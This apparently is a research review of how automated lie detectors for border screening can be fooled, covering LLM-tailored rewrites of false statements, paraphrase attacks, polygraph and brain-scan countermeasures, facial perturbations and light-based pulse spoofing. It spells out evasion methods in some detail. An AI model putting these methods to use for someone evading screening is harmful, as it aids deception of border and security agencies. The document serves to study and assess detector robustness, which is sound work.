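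In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out that two different texts are never truly indistinguishable. They propose four limits that an attack may have to respect: it keeps the meaning, adds no grammatical errors, changes few characters and arouses no suspicion in a reader. In one of their examples, changing "film" to "films" in a hostile review switched the software's verdict from negative to positive.

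Many published attacks used looser standards for preserving meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well two well-known synonym-swapping programs had preserved the meaning of film reviews. The programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that the team thought a valid attack should reach. When the team tightened the rules for the better-rated program, its attack success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20. A success rate therefore means little unless readers know which rewrites the researchers accepted as valid.

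Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object to the strict standard for the opposite reason. Real attackers seldom need to hide a change from someone who could compare it with the original. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can visibly crop the picture to escape automatic detection, because viewers only want to watch the fight. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, raise the same question about text.

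Gilmer and colleagues have the better argument when liars write their own statements. The officer sees only the final version, which must contain the false claim and sound like something a traveller might write, but need not resemble any earlier draft. The stricter standard, which requires the rewording to stay close to the original, is still useful for finding out what a detector responds to. If the content stays the same and the verdict changes, the detector was responding to style. Both rewriting experiments used an intermediate standard. They let attackers change every sentence, then checked whether the story had stayed the same.

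### Attacks aimed at a particular judge

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, trained two detectors on true and invented stories from Hippocorpus. One was a fine-tuned language model (FLAN-T5), and the other counted how often 321 words and phrases appeared. In the first of two studies, GPT-4-turbo rewrote only the 262 invented stories, to make them look truthful to people. It wrote one set without further guidance and another with added details that nobody could easily check.

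In the second study, a newer model, GPT-4o, rewrote each lie in two more ways, one tailored to human readers who look for detail and the other to the word-counting detector. For the second version, GPT-4o was given the type of detector, the detector's score for the story and the ten words or phrases that mattered most. It made one attempt, without being given the result. Kleinberg and colleagues call this a grey-box attack because the attacker has more information than in a black-box attack but less than in a white-box attack.

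| Detector | Rewrite of the lies | Accuracy | Lies flagged | Truths flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | None | 78% | 80% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned model | No guidance | 71% | 65% | 23% |
| Fine-tuned model | Uncheckable details added | 77% | 77% | 23% |
| Word counts | None | 64% | 80% | 54% |
| Word counts | No guidance | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Word counts | Uncheckable details added | 65% | 82% | 54% |
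| Word counts | Tailored to human readers | 63% | 77% | 53% |
| Word counts | Tailored to this detector | 51% | 55% | 54% |

Only the last attack reduced a detector's accuracy to chance. The software then flagged 55 percent of lies and 54 percent of truths, so a flag was almost useless to an officer. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that success depends on target alignment, which means tailoring the rewrite to the judge who will assess it. In their summary, they report an accuracy of 63 to 78 percent for attacks without alignment. The 78 percent matches the result for unaltered stories, and accuracy in the unaligned tests with rewritten lies ranged from 63 to 77 percent.

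The detector that failed was not very accurate even on unaltered stories. If its scores followed the two bell curves described earlier, the average lie scored about 0.74 standard deviations above the average truth before the attack. The aligned attack lowered the lies' scores by about 0.72 standard deviations, which removed nearly all of that gap. The same shift would leave the fine-tuned model flagging 55 percent of lies and 24 percent of truths, for an accuracy of around 65 percent. This is a projection, because Kleinberg and colleagues did not attack the fine-tuned model. Its design also makes it harder for an attacker to find out which words matter.

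The results for people followed a similar pattern. In the first study, 981 participants each assessed ten stories. Some judged directly how truthful each story was, and others rated only how detailed it was, a cue that had helped people detect lies in earlier research. On unaltered stories, the direct judges performed at chance, with an AUC of 0.51, and the detail raters did slightly better, at 0.58. After GPT-4-turbo rewrote the lies without guidance, the direct judges found them more believable than the true stories. The effect size for the detail raters fell from 0.30 to 0.21 and no longer differed reliably from zero. Kleinberg and colleagues interpret this result as a failure of the detail method, but the uncertainty around each effect size is much larger than the difference between them.

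The second study gives clearer evidence. When GPT-4o tailored lies to readers who look for detail, 302 new participants did no better than chance at telling them from truths (effect size −0.04), but the software remained almost as accurate as before. When GPT-4o tailored the lies to the software, people could still tell them from truths to some extent (effect size 0.36). Using officers and software together would give an agency limited protection, since an effect size of 0.36 corresponds to about 57 percent accuracy, and the study did not test rewrites meant to fool both.

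Kleinberg and colleagues checked in two ways whether the rewrites had kept their meaning. They compared embeddings of each original story and its rewrite, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. The average was 0.91 for rewrites aimed at people and 0.95 for those aimed at the detector. They also asked 244 people whether each statement followed realistically from the summary it was based on, and the rewrites scored about as well as the originals. Neither check is strict. A three-sentence summary omits most of a story's details, so an attacker could change those details without lowering the rating.

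Some of the rewrites also read oddly. In a story about a mother's operation, the version tailored to the detector describes "the recent expertise of the doctors" as a comfort. "Recent" was one of the detector's ten most influential words.

GPT-4o also tended to shorten the lies it rewrote. Those tailored to the detector averaged 215 words, compared with 358 for the true stories. By the same bell-curve arithmetic, someone who compared only lengths could have sorted roughly two-thirds of the stories correctly, while the word-counting detector did no better than chance. But this difference in length existed only because nobody had rewritten the true stories, and an attacker who controlled length more carefully would remove it.

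### Ten attempts with feedback

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) let attackers find out by trial and error what the detector looked for, instead of telling them. Their detector was ModernBERT, a recent language model, fine-tuned on Hippocorpus stories cut to about 500 characters. It classified 78 percent of the test stories correctly, with an AUC of 0.86.

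Pfründer and colleagues gave the attackers only stories that the detector had classified correctly with at least 80 percent confidence. A tiny change can reverse a verdict close to the threshold, and the researchers wanted the attackers to face comparable tasks. This left 262 stories, 55 percent of which were lies.

Researchers recruited 330 people online and asked each to reword one story so that the detector reversed its verdict. The new version had to keep the meaning, use correct grammar, sound natural and stay nearly the same length. The language model Llama 3.3 did the same task 330 times with stories from the same pool. After each attempt, the person or model saw the new verdict and the detector's confidence in it. The task ended when the verdict changed or after ten attempts.

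Pfründer and colleagues excluded 52 attacks by Llama because it had shortened the text too much, and 37 by people who had failed attention checks. A separate group of 349 raters then judged, on a scale from 1 to 5, how realistically each version followed from the story's summary. Llama's rewrites averaged 3.66, the originals 3.56 and the human rewrites 3.15. The team removed the 70 human rewrites with the lowest ratings, after which the rest no longer differed strongly from the originals. That left 223 attacks by people and 278 by Llama. Morris and colleagues recommend a more direct check, in which raters compare each rewrite with its original and say whether it preserves the meaning.

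The counts in the next table follow from the published percentages and group sizes.

| Attacker | Lies that passed as true | Truths that came out as lies | Detector's accuracy afterwards | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69 of 131 (52.7%) | 48 of 92 (52.2%) | 48% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 | 145 of 160 (90.6%) | 5 of 118 (4.2%) | 46% | 0.77 |

Llama was much better than people at disguising lies, and it needed an average of 2.4 attempts to reach its best result on a lie, compared with 4.2 for people. But it almost never made a true story look false, whereas people did so about half the time.

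One of the lies describes a breakfast of waffles with a niece. The detector rated the original 84 percent likely to be deceptive. One participant's first rewrite kept the restaurant, the blueberries, the hour of conversation and the good weather, and the detector rated it 78 percent likely to be truthful. The rewrite lowered the score s from 1.66 to −1.25, a drop of 2.9, when 1.7 would have been enough to reverse the verdict. The detector rated Llama's first rewrite of the same story 50.4 percent likely to be deceptive, just short of a reversal.

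The participant mostly replaced gushing phrases with plain ones and joined short sentences together. The rewrite also contains small errors, such as a lower-case "i", and changes a particular day to "one of our usual days together", so it might not count under the strictest rules for text attacks. An officer reading a traveller's form, however, would have no reason to object to either change.

Pfründer and colleagues measured 30 features of the wording to find out how human attackers and Llama reworded statements. To make a lie look true, people used fewer words about thinking and scored higher on a combined measure of sensory detail, context and emotion. To make a truth look false, they did the reverse, as theories of deception would predict. Llama used fewer words about thinking and scored higher on the combined measure for both goals.

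They suggest two reasons for this. Developers train language models to be honest, which may leave the models without usable knowledge of how liars write. Detectors may also lean towards "truthful" when a statement shows no signs of lying, so disguising a lie only requires removing some of those signs, while making a true statement look false requires adding convincing ones.

People succeeded equally often in both directions. That would be surprising if the detector strongly favoured one answer, so it counts against the second reason. On unaltered stories, ModernBERT was also better at recognising lies (83 percent) than truths (73 percent). The asymmetry seems to come mainly from the attacker, and it may be partly specific to Llama. Pfründer and colleagues tried two other models but chose Llama because it moved the scores most overall. One of the others, Qwen 3, lowered the detector's confidence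 in true stories by 17 points on average, compared with under 10 for Llama.

### Why the ranking can survive when the verdicts fail

After Llama's attacks, the detector's accuracy was below 50%, but its AUC was still 0.77. The two figures can differ this way because accuracy depends on the decision threshold and AUC does not.

A detector might give four truths deception scores of 4, 8, 15 and 35 percent, and four rewritten lies scores of 12, 30, 42 and 45 percent. At a threshold of 50 percent, it labels all eight statements true, so it catches no lies and its accuracy is 50 percent. But the lie scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one truth and one lie, which gives an AUC of 0.81.

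Llama's attacks lowered the deception scores of lies by about 60 points on average and hardly changed the scores of truths, which had started at 20 percent or less. Each attack stopped as soon as the verdict changed, so lies were unlikely to fall far below the threshold. Most lies ended up below it but still scored higher than most truths. People disrupted this ranking more because they also raised the scores of many truths.

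The attacks reduced the AUC for the attacked group from 1 to 0.77 and 0.59. It was exactly 1 before the attacks because every lie in the group had scored at least 80 percent and every truth at most 20 percent. The AUC of 0.86 covers all 505 test stories, so it is the wrong baseline for judging this damage.

An agency might lower its threshold to make use of the surviving ranking. In the example with eight statements, a threshold of 25 would catch three of the four lies and flag one truth. But an attacker with feedback would keep rewriting until the score fell below the new threshold.

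### Rewording without any intent to fool the detector

Pfründer and colleagues also tested whether paraphrasing alone could change the detector's verdict. They had Llama paraphrase the stories once, with no mention of lies or lie detection, and 35.4 percent of the lies then passed as true. When they asked Llama to change the verdict, 53.8 percent passed at the first attempt and 90.6 percent within ten. Asking for a different verdict therefore added about 18 percentage points, and further attempts with feedback added another 37.

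Part of the effect could be regression to the mean. The team had selected stories with extreme scores, and some of those were extreme by luck, so almost any new wording would bring them closer to the middle. But the true stories had extreme scores too, and plain paraphrasing lowered the detector's confidence in them by only about one point and changed the verdict for fewer than 1 percent. Chance alone is unlikely to have moved the false stories 32 points towards the middle while barely affecting the true ones. A more likely explanation is that Llama's ordinary prose, with its longer words and sentences, resembles what this detector had learned to classify as truthful.

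Rewording can also make detectors of AI-written text less accurate. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports a test in which researchers paraphrased 100 human-written and 100 AI-written documents five times each before scoring them. For one detector, the gap between the two groups' average scores shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, and the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. The paraphrases had the paraphrasing program's style, which hid much of the original author's.

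This matters at borders because an interpreter, translation software or an official summarising a long answer may have chosen the words that the detector scores. Pfründer and colleagues warn that any such step could make a lie look truthful. Neither experiment tested translation, and a close translation may preserve more of the speaker's habits than a free paraphrase does. If translation did have the same effect, the detector would miss more lies told in a foreign language than in the language it was trained on. The agency might not notice, because false alarms would not increase and prompt complaints from honest travellers, and it could mistake the low number of flags for evidence that these travellers were unusually honest.

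A different translator or program could just as easily push scores toward deception, and truthful people would then be judged deceptive because of the translation's style. An agency would have to check each combination of language and translation tool, and repeat the check whenever a supplier updated its software. Writing assistants cause the same problem on application forms, since both honest and dishonest people use them to tidy up their sentences.

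### How far the results reach

Rewrites that were not aimed at a detector affected some detectors more than others. In the 2025 experiment, they made no difference to the word-counting model but raised the share of lies that the fine-tuned model missed from 20 to 35 percent. The fine-tuned model is the better comparison for ModernBERT, which missed a third of the lies after a plain paraphrase in the 2026 experiment. Detectors that pick up subtler patterns of style may be more accurate on unaltered text but also more exposed to a change of style. This is only a guess, because the comparison covers only three detectors and involves different rewriting programs and stories of different lengths.

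The 2026 success rates apply to stories the detector classified with high confidence. Lies closer to the threshold should be easier to disguise because their scores need to fall less. If Llama had disguised 90.6 percent of all the lies that ModernBERT originally caught, the detector's sensitivity would have dropped from 83 percent to about 8 percent. Pfründer and colleagues did not test this.

The attacks are also weak evidence about better-designed detectors. ModernBERT had learned to tell true from false in one set of stories and did poorly on other kinds of text, even unaltered. It was right 57 percent of the time on hotel reviews, 56 percent on statements about intentions and 59 percent on courtroom transcripts. In a collection of opinions, it flagged 94 percent of the false ones and 92 percent of the sincere ones. A detector that relies on such narrow patterns gives an attacker a lot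 to exploit. One that relied on details an officer could verify might be harder to fool by rewording, because the liar would have to change the facts in the statement.

Unlike travelers in a border interview, the people who invented the stories were paid to imagine an event that had happened to somebody else, and they faced no consequences if they were unconvincing. They were arguably writing fiction, so the detectors learned to separate memory from imagination, which is related to lying but different from it. The imagined stories also came from fewer writers, who contributed about two each, while nearly every writer of a remembered story contributed just one. Neither experiment reports splitting the stories by writer between training and test sets, so identity leakage may have inflated the detectors' accuracy.

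All three researchers from the 2025 experiment also worked on the later one, and both used the same collection of stories. An independent team with different material could get different numbers. Newer language models may well be better at the task than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3. However, the human judges in 2025 had no warning that some stories were rewrites, and simple software could tell Llama's rewrites from the originals almost perfectly.

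Liars have less opportunity to reword their answers in a spoken interview than in a written statement. Somebody answering a kiosk's yes-or-no questions has no text to revise, and nobody can reword the answer to an unexpected follow-up question in advance. A traveller could still prepare an account with a language model and memorise it, but neither experiment tested whether rewording would still help when the account is spoken aloud. A person who fills in a visa application or a security questionnaire can take days and use any software they like. They would not normally see the detector's score, so the single-attempt results are a better guide to their chances than the 90.6 percent that Llama reached with feedback.

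## How face, voice and body signals can be altered

A kiosk may record a traveller's face, voice and pulse as well as their words. Someone can alter these signals at three points. An attacker with a stored recording can spend hours editing it and change every pixel. An attacker who intercepts the live feed between the camera and the software has to make each edit within a fraction of a second. A traveller can normally change only what happens in front of the camera, through their own behaviour or the light on their face.

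An attack that succeeds on a stored file may fail in front of a camera. A file edit can darken one pixel and brighten the one next to it, but a lamp lights a whole area and can only add light. A person also moves and breathes between attempts, while a file stays the same.

### Trained countermeasures against the polygraph

Most of what researchers know about how people alter their own signals comes from the polygraph. In a comparison question test, the examiner compares the body's responses to questions about the offence with its responses to other uncomfortable questions. In a concealed information test, the examiner presents several similar items, including one that only a guilty person would recognise, such as the stolen object, and looks for a stronger response to that item. Both tests measure a difference between two sets of responses, and a countermeasure works by shrinking that difference.

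*Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* (1996) describes a mock-crime experiment with 40 people. Some of those with guilty knowledge learned how the test worked and trained in either a physical or a mental countermeasure. All participants could earn money by producing a truthful result, and the testers used standard field equipment. Both countermeasures made the test less accurate, and the physical one had the larger effect.

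The experiment was one of a series by Charles Honts and his colleagues in which about half of the guilty participants who received expert training beat the test. In the bell-curve model described earlier, a drop of about 0.77 standard deviations in liars' scores would be enough for a typical laboratory polygraph to miss half of them.

The National Research Council is cautious about these results. Honts's group produced most of the evidence for large effects. All the experiments used mock crimes, and in most, the examiners were researchers or their assistants. Few studies checked whether a technique had changed the body's responses in the intended way. Other researchers found weaker effects from mental techniques, and one found that post-hypnotic suggestion did not work. The results for drugs also conflict. In one early experiment a tranquilliser made guilty knowledge harder to detect, but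 a later experiment with the same drug and dose found no effect.

The council found no published research on highly motivated people with extensive training, such as foreign agents, who would worry a security agency most. Real consequences might make countermeasures more or less effective than in a laboratory.

Examiners often claim that they can spot countermeasures. An early experiment by Honts's group supported this claim, but examiners did poorly in later experiments. Motion sensors can reveal some physical techniques, while the council found no evidence that examiners can detect mental ones.

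Honest people use countermeasures too, because they fear failing. Some techniques make a truthful person look more deceptive, and several agencies told the council that they may treat suspected countermeasures like a failed test. People try countermeasures even without training. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception* (Honts, Raskin and colleagues, 1988) reports that 60 percent of the guilty participants in four mock-crime experiments said they had tried to influence the result, mostly by relaxing or controlling their breathing.

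These findings apply only partly to automated lie detectors. A camera that accurately measures pulse or breathing would pick up a real change in the body, however the person produced it. But mental techniques seem to act mainly on skin conductance, according to the National Research Council, and an ordinary camera does not measure that. A kiosk may also have no examiner watching for odd movements, although developers could train software to detect them.

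### Covert movements in a brain scanner

Researchers have run concealed information tests using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The scanners are impractical for a border post, but the experiments show whether people can interfere with brain signals, which might seem harder to control than sweat or breathing.

In 2011, Giorgio Ganis and colleagues showed people their own date of birth among unfamiliar dates. Recognising the birthday normally produced a stronger response in certain brain regions. Participants then made tiny, covert finger and toe movements when some of the other dates appeared. The movements made those dates stand out more, and the test became less accurate.

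Ganis also worked on a 2019 follow-up by Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests*. The team points out that a scanner could reveal the covert movements through activity in the part of the brain that controls movement, so they tested a purely mental technique. Participants directed their attention so that the secret item felt less meaningful and the other items more so.

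Twenty students provided usable data. Each viewed single digits in the scanner under three conditions: without knowing which digit was the secret one, while hiding that they knew it, and while using the mental technique to hide it. The technique generally made the analyses less accurate at telling knowledge from ignorance, but the drop was statistically significant only for brain regions chosen in advance, not for the whole brain.

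Hsu and colleagues suggest that whole-brain analyses may be more robust, but the accuracy of these analyses was relatively low to begin with, so it had less room to fall. Some of the drop could also reflect boredom or habituation, because everyone used the mental technique last, after seeing the secret digit many times. The researchers chose this order to stop participants from using the technique too early.

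Some researchers have redesigned concealed information tests to make them harder to interfere with. Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014), in *Countering Countermeasures*, propose showing items so fast that people barely perceive the unfamiliar ones and have little time to react deliberately. Others record the P300, a brain wave that follows a meaningful stimulus. *The effect of mental countermeasures* cites several experiments in which a newer P300 test, the complex trial protocol, resisted various countermeasures. However, all these tests require an item that the guilty person knows and the innocent person does not, and a border agency rarely has one when it asks a stranger about their plans.

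### One pattern that works on many faces

Detectors that analyse faces may use micro-expressions. In *AdverFacial*, Low, Tanvy and colleagues (2022) attacked software that classifies these brief facial movements by emotion. They wanted to hide people's emotions from automatic analysis to protect their privacy.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes once and adds to many videos. To compute it, a program starts with a blank pattern and adds it to each training video in turn. If the classifier still gives its original answer, the program finds the smallest extra change that would alter the answer and adds that change to the pattern. It scales the pattern back whenever the pattern exceeds a set limit, and stops once the pattern changes enough of the classifier's answers.

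The pattern in this case was one small colour shift per frame, applied equally to every pixel. A 96-frame clip therefore needed only 288 numbers (96 frames × 3 colours). The shift was limited to 0.031 on a scale from −1 to 1, about 1.6 percent of the full range, so the altered video would look almost the same to a person.

The researchers tested the pattern on three collections of videos. In one, SMIC, people in a simulated interrogation room watched emotional clips and tried to keep a straight face under threat of punishment. The pattern fooled the classifier on 62 to 68 percent of the test videos, depending on the collection. An older method that adds a pattern around the edge of the picture fooled it on 19 to 32 percent.

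Those figures come from a white-box attack. Low and colleagues computed one pattern for each of two neural networks and also tried each pattern on the other network. The success rates there were 55 and 62 percent, compared with 68 to 70 percent on the original targets. An attacker without access to a detector's parameters could therefore try building a similar detector, computing a pattern for it, and using that pattern on the real one. The real detector might be harder to fool than these figures suggest, because both networks were trained on the same videos.

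The results are also less precise than they look, because only a fifth of each collection, between 33 and 51 clips, was available for testing. The published results omit the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered videos, so it is unclear how many of the clips that "fooled" them would have been misclassified anyway.

A changed emotion label would not necessarily reverse a lie detector's verdict. If the detector treated both fear and disgust as signs of deception, confusing them would make no difference. The researchers also edited stored videos. Coloured light could in principle imitate a uniform tint during a live recording, but it would have to stay synchronised with the camera's frames while the face moved, and the researchers did not test this.

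### The voice

There is little direct evidence about deliberate attacks on voice-based lie detectors, but how the software works suggests its likely weak points. The software usually measures pitch, loudness, pauses and voice quality, and may compare each answer with the same person's earlier answers, as the Nogales kiosk did.

Such a comparison removes constant differences between people, such as a naturally high voice, but makes every later verdict depend on the answers to the opening questions. Suppose a traveller's pitch in those answers averages 200 hertz with a standard deviation of 5. A later answer at 212 hertz is 2.4 standard deviations above the baseline, and a system with a threshold of 2 would flag it. If noise in the hall had doubled the measured spread to 10 hertz, the same answer would be only 1.2 standard deviations above and would pass. An unusually quiet or steady start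 could instead make an honest person's normal variation look suspicious.

The room and microphone can also alter many voice features at once, which may be one reason sound alone was enough to tell the competition datasets apart. It is unknown how often someone could get a particular verdict by changing the room or microphone.

### How ordinary conditions distort a pulse reading

Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) works because haemoglobin in the blood absorbs light. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin, which changes the colour of the light the skin reflects. The change in intensity is typically less than 1 percent, according to *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations* (Zhou, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2025). A typical program finds the face, averages the colour of the skin in each frame, separates the pulse from other colour changes, and takes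 the strongest remaining rhythm as the heart rate.

Anything that changes the skin's apparent colour about as much as the pulse does can disrupt the pulse reading. A flickering lamp or passing shadow changes the light on the skin, and a turn of the head changes the angle at which the skin reflects it. Darker skin absorbs more light, so less of the light reaching the camera carries the pulse signal. Cameras also differ in how they process colour, and video compression can discard small colour changes.

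A program also needs a longer recording to measure heart rate more precisely. With a recording of T seconds, a standard frequency analysis can separate heart rates that are about 60/T beats per minute apart. That is 2 beats per minute for a 30-second recording and 12 for a 5-second one. A yes-or-no answer takes a second or two, so a precise reading would usually span several questions, and the software could not easily link it to one of them.

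A 2026 rPPG competition, described by Zhu and colleagues, measured how much unfamiliar conditions affect accuracy. In the first phase, three teams estimated pulse in new clips from a video collection they had partly trained on, which included varied skin tones, lighting and movement. In the second phase, they estimated pulse in videos of drivers from a collection they had not trained on. The table gives the average error in beats per minute and the correlation between estimated and true pulse, where 1 would be perfect.

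| Team | Error, familiar collection | Correlation | Error, drivers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDMU_ZZU | 3.2 | 0.86 | 17.8 | 0.04 |
| RPM_HFUT | 6.7 | 0.57 | 10.6 | 0.26 |
| zin_chou | 15.2 | 0.05 | 17.7 | 0.06 |

The winner of the first phase came last in the second, where its estimates were almost unrelated to the drivers' real pulse. Errors at a border could well be smaller, because a kiosk with fixed lighting is an easier setting than a car, but an agency could not infer the size of those errors from a test on familiar footage.

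### Faking a pulse in a file and on a face

*Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (Speth, Vance and colleagues, 2021) tested the same kind of attack on stored video and on people in front of a camera. Securiport, a border-security company, sponsored the work. In the digital tests, the team attacked RPNet, a neural network that estimates pulse, using interviews with 11 people from a deception-detection dataset. Their program changed each colour value by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255 to move the estimate toward a false pulse the team had chosen.

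They then restricted the program to changes a simple lamp could make. It had to apply the same colour shift to the whole frame, could only add light, and had no access to the person's real pulse. They also built a small coloured light from cheap electronics and placed it close to the faces of four volunteers. They tested the light on RPNet and on two older methods, POS and CHROM, which extract the pulse with fixed formulas.

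In the table, success means the share of the time that the estimate was closer to the false pulse than to the real one. The last column shows how far, on average, the estimate was from the real pulse.

| Where the change was made | Estimator | Success | Error (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File, any pixel | RPNet | 99.9% | 67.8 |
| File, lamp-like changes only | RPNet | 92.9% | 63.0 |
| Light on the face | RPNet | 29.8% | 26.9 |
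| Light on the face | POS | 93.0% | 102.8 |
| Light on the face | CHROM | 5.9% | 2.7 |

RPNet was far more resistant to the real light than the digital simulation had suggested. The two tests used different people and different false pulses, and the physical test included an unrealistic target of 300 beats per minute. But even if every attempt at that target failed, success at the other three targets would have averaged only about 40 percent. One reason was that the light was weak and had to be very close to the face.

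A physical attack can also work better than expected. The researchers designed the light using RPNet and made no adjustments for POS, yet it fooled POS 93 percent of the time. CHROM was much harder to fool, partly because it filters out rhythms below 42 and above 240 beats per minute, which excluded two of the four false pulses. When the team removed the filter, CHROM's error rose from 2.7 to 86 beats per minute. The attack's success therefore depended largely on the formula and filter, which a border agency might never see.

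Someone who wanted to look calm would need to make a fast pulse appear slower. RPNet resisted the slowest false pulse, 40 beats per minute, and was most vulnerable at 120 and 200. With POS, the four targets had equal amounts of video and an average success rate of 93 percent, so the slowest must have worked at least 72 percent of the time. But a pulse of 40 is so low that it might look suspicious, and the tests did not include an ordinary resting pulse of 60 or 70.

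Speth and colleagues also shone the light on a 3D-printed face mask, and all three programs detected a pulse. The RPNet and POS readings were within 2 beats of the false target at least 99 percent of the time. Some face-recognition systems check for a pulse to confirm that a face belongs to a living person, and this result suggests that the check is unreliable on its own. The false pulse was weaker than a real one, though, which might help software to recognise it.

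Other researchers have altered or removed the pulse in video to protect people's health information. Zhou and colleagues compress a video into numerical form, combine it with a requested heart rate between 60 and 120 beats per minute, and rebuild the face with that pulse. The result looks almost identical to the original, and its measured pulse differs from the requested rate by an average of 10 beats per minute. That may be accurate enough to disguise a racing heart but not to imitate a small rise after one question. The method also makes the pulse smoother and more regular, so a detector that measures natural variation between heartbeats might detect the edit.

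Such tools can alter a live feed only if they run fast enough. The survey *Visual Content Privacy Protection* (2023) describes PulseEdit as too slow for real-time video and weak against pulse estimators based on deep learning, and a later neural-network method as faster and more effective. If an attacker could run such software between the camera and the detector, there would be no light or odd movement for anyone at the checkpoint to notice.

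### Whether more channels make faking harder

Developers such as Nunamaker reply that people cannot control many channels at once, and polygraph practice offers some support. Police in Japan routinely use concealed information tests, and their examiners record several signals at once. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* explains that this reduces the effect of mental countermeasures, which altered skin conductance but not breathing in two earlier studies. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* describes an experiment in which both mental and physical techniques weakened detection from the skin but not from breathing.

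How much protection extra channels give depends on how the software combines them. Suppose a detector adds the scores from three independent channels, each with an effect size of 0.8. The combined effect size is √(3 × 0.8²) = 1.39, and the best threshold catches 76 percent of liars while flagging 24 percent of truthful people. The next table shows what happens if liars alter some channels and the threshold stays the same. Liars neutralise a channel when they make their average score on it equal to that of truth-tellers.

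| Change to the liars' channels | Liars flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| One neutralised | 59% |
| Two neutralised | 41% |
| All three neutralised | 24% |
| One pushed to 1.6 below the truth-tellers' average | 24% |

As developers argue, a detector keeps some value when one channel is neutralised. But the last row shows that an attacker who can push a single channel far enough can cancel the evidence from the other two. Developers can prevent this by capping each channel's influence or by checking whether the channels agree, for example by flagging a very slow pulse in someone who is breathing fast. The effect sizes here are invented, but the same problem arises in any detector that adds up channels without a cap.

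Several signals may also become unreliable at once. Relaxation can slow both pulse and breathing, and a camera that measures pulse and facial movement uses the same pixels for both. The attacks on micro-expressions and on pulse both relied on a faint colour shift across the whole picture, so one shift might affect both readings, though neither team tested this.

No published study appears to have tested an attack on a complete border system, from the kiosk's questions to the flag on the officer's screen. Speth and colleagues came closest by altering real people's readings in front of a camera, but they measured only the pulse estimate. Whether a false reading of 120 beats per minute would raise a traveller's deception score depends on the weight the detector gives to pulse, the person's baseline and the other channels.

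## From a score to a decision at the border

Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project that fed a deception score into an assessment of each traveller's risk. It was meant for non-EU travellers crossing the EU's land borders, and volunteers tried it in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. The developers published a description of the deception module and the results of one small test, which are enough to estimate how much a border guard could learn from a flag.

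### The virtual border guard

The interview took place before the journey. According to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers*, the traveller logged on to a website, uploaded an image of their passport and answered questions from an animated policeman while a webcam filmed their face. The website then issued a QR code. At the border, a guard scanned the code, took fingerprints, compared the face from the interview with the passport, and saw a score out of 100 on a tablet.

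The deception module, called ADDS (Automated Deception Detection System), used software named Silent Talker from Manchester Metropolitan University. O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain how it works. One set of neural networks finds the head and eyes in each video frame, and another determines their state, such as a half-closed left eye. The software summarises 38 measurements of this kind over one second of video. A final network gives that second a score d between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for a whole answer is the average over its n usable seconds:

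D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

An answer counts as deceptive if D is at least 0.05 and as truthful if D is at most −0.05. Anything in between remains unclassified.

A small change in the average score can reverse the verdict. Suppose the three seconds of a short answer score 0.5, −0.3 and 0. The average is 0.07, so the answer counts as deceptive. If a shadow across the face lowered the last score to −0.4, the average would be −0.07 and the answer would count as truthful.

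The developers also planned to let each deception score influence the rest of the interview. Crockett, Stoklas and colleagues (2018), in *Adapted Psychological Profiling Verses the Right to an Explainable Decision*, describe an interview of 16 questions, lasting less than two and a half minutes, in which the on-screen guard would look puzzled, neutral or positive depending on the scores so far. A mistaken early score could therefore produce a puzzled look that unsettles an honest traveller and affects later answers. The published test used a still picture of the guard, so it could not show whether this happens.

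A separate program, the Risk Based Assessment Tool, combined the deception score with the results of biometric and other checks and recommended green (proceed), amber (a second check) or red (refusal). Neither paper gives the weight of the deception score, so it is unclear how often a change in that score alone would change the colour.

Crockett and colleagues, like Nunamaker, argue that the system's many channels make it hard to fool, but neither paper reports an experiment in which anyone tried.

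### A test on 32 people

O'Shea and colleagues recorded 32 people, although they report 30 in their abstract. Fifteen packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items and answered questions truthfully. The other 17 received a false identity and an invented relative, and an accomplice of the researchers hid a forbidden item in each person's perfume box. Depending on the scenario, the item was a test tube of pretend infectious material, soap powder posing as drugs, or seeds. Everyone then answered 13 questions, delivered in a synthetic voice alongside the still picture.

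The software classified almost 97 percent of the test material correctly when its training data included other seconds of video from the same people, which is the identity leakage described earlier. To test it on unfamiliar people, the developers held back one truthful and one deceptive participant and trained the software on the other 30. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. The intervals in the table are calculated from the nine published results.

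| Held-back participants | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 75.6% | 38% and 100% | 57% to 94% |
| Deceptive | 73.7% | 10% and 100% | 47% to 100% |
| Both, averaged by pair | 74.6% | 43% and 100% | 61% to 89% |

Each interval treats a pair as one observation, because one person's answers resemble one another. The nine pair averages have a standard deviation of 18.2 points, which gives a margin of 2.31 × 18.2 / √9 = 14 points either side of the average, where 2.31 is the usual multiplier for a sample of nine. Counting people gives a similar result, with the software judging most answers correctly for 13 of the 18 held-back participants, or 72 percent (interval 49 to 88 percent). These intervals are probably too narrow, since the same person could be drawn more than once and the nine training sets were nearly identical.

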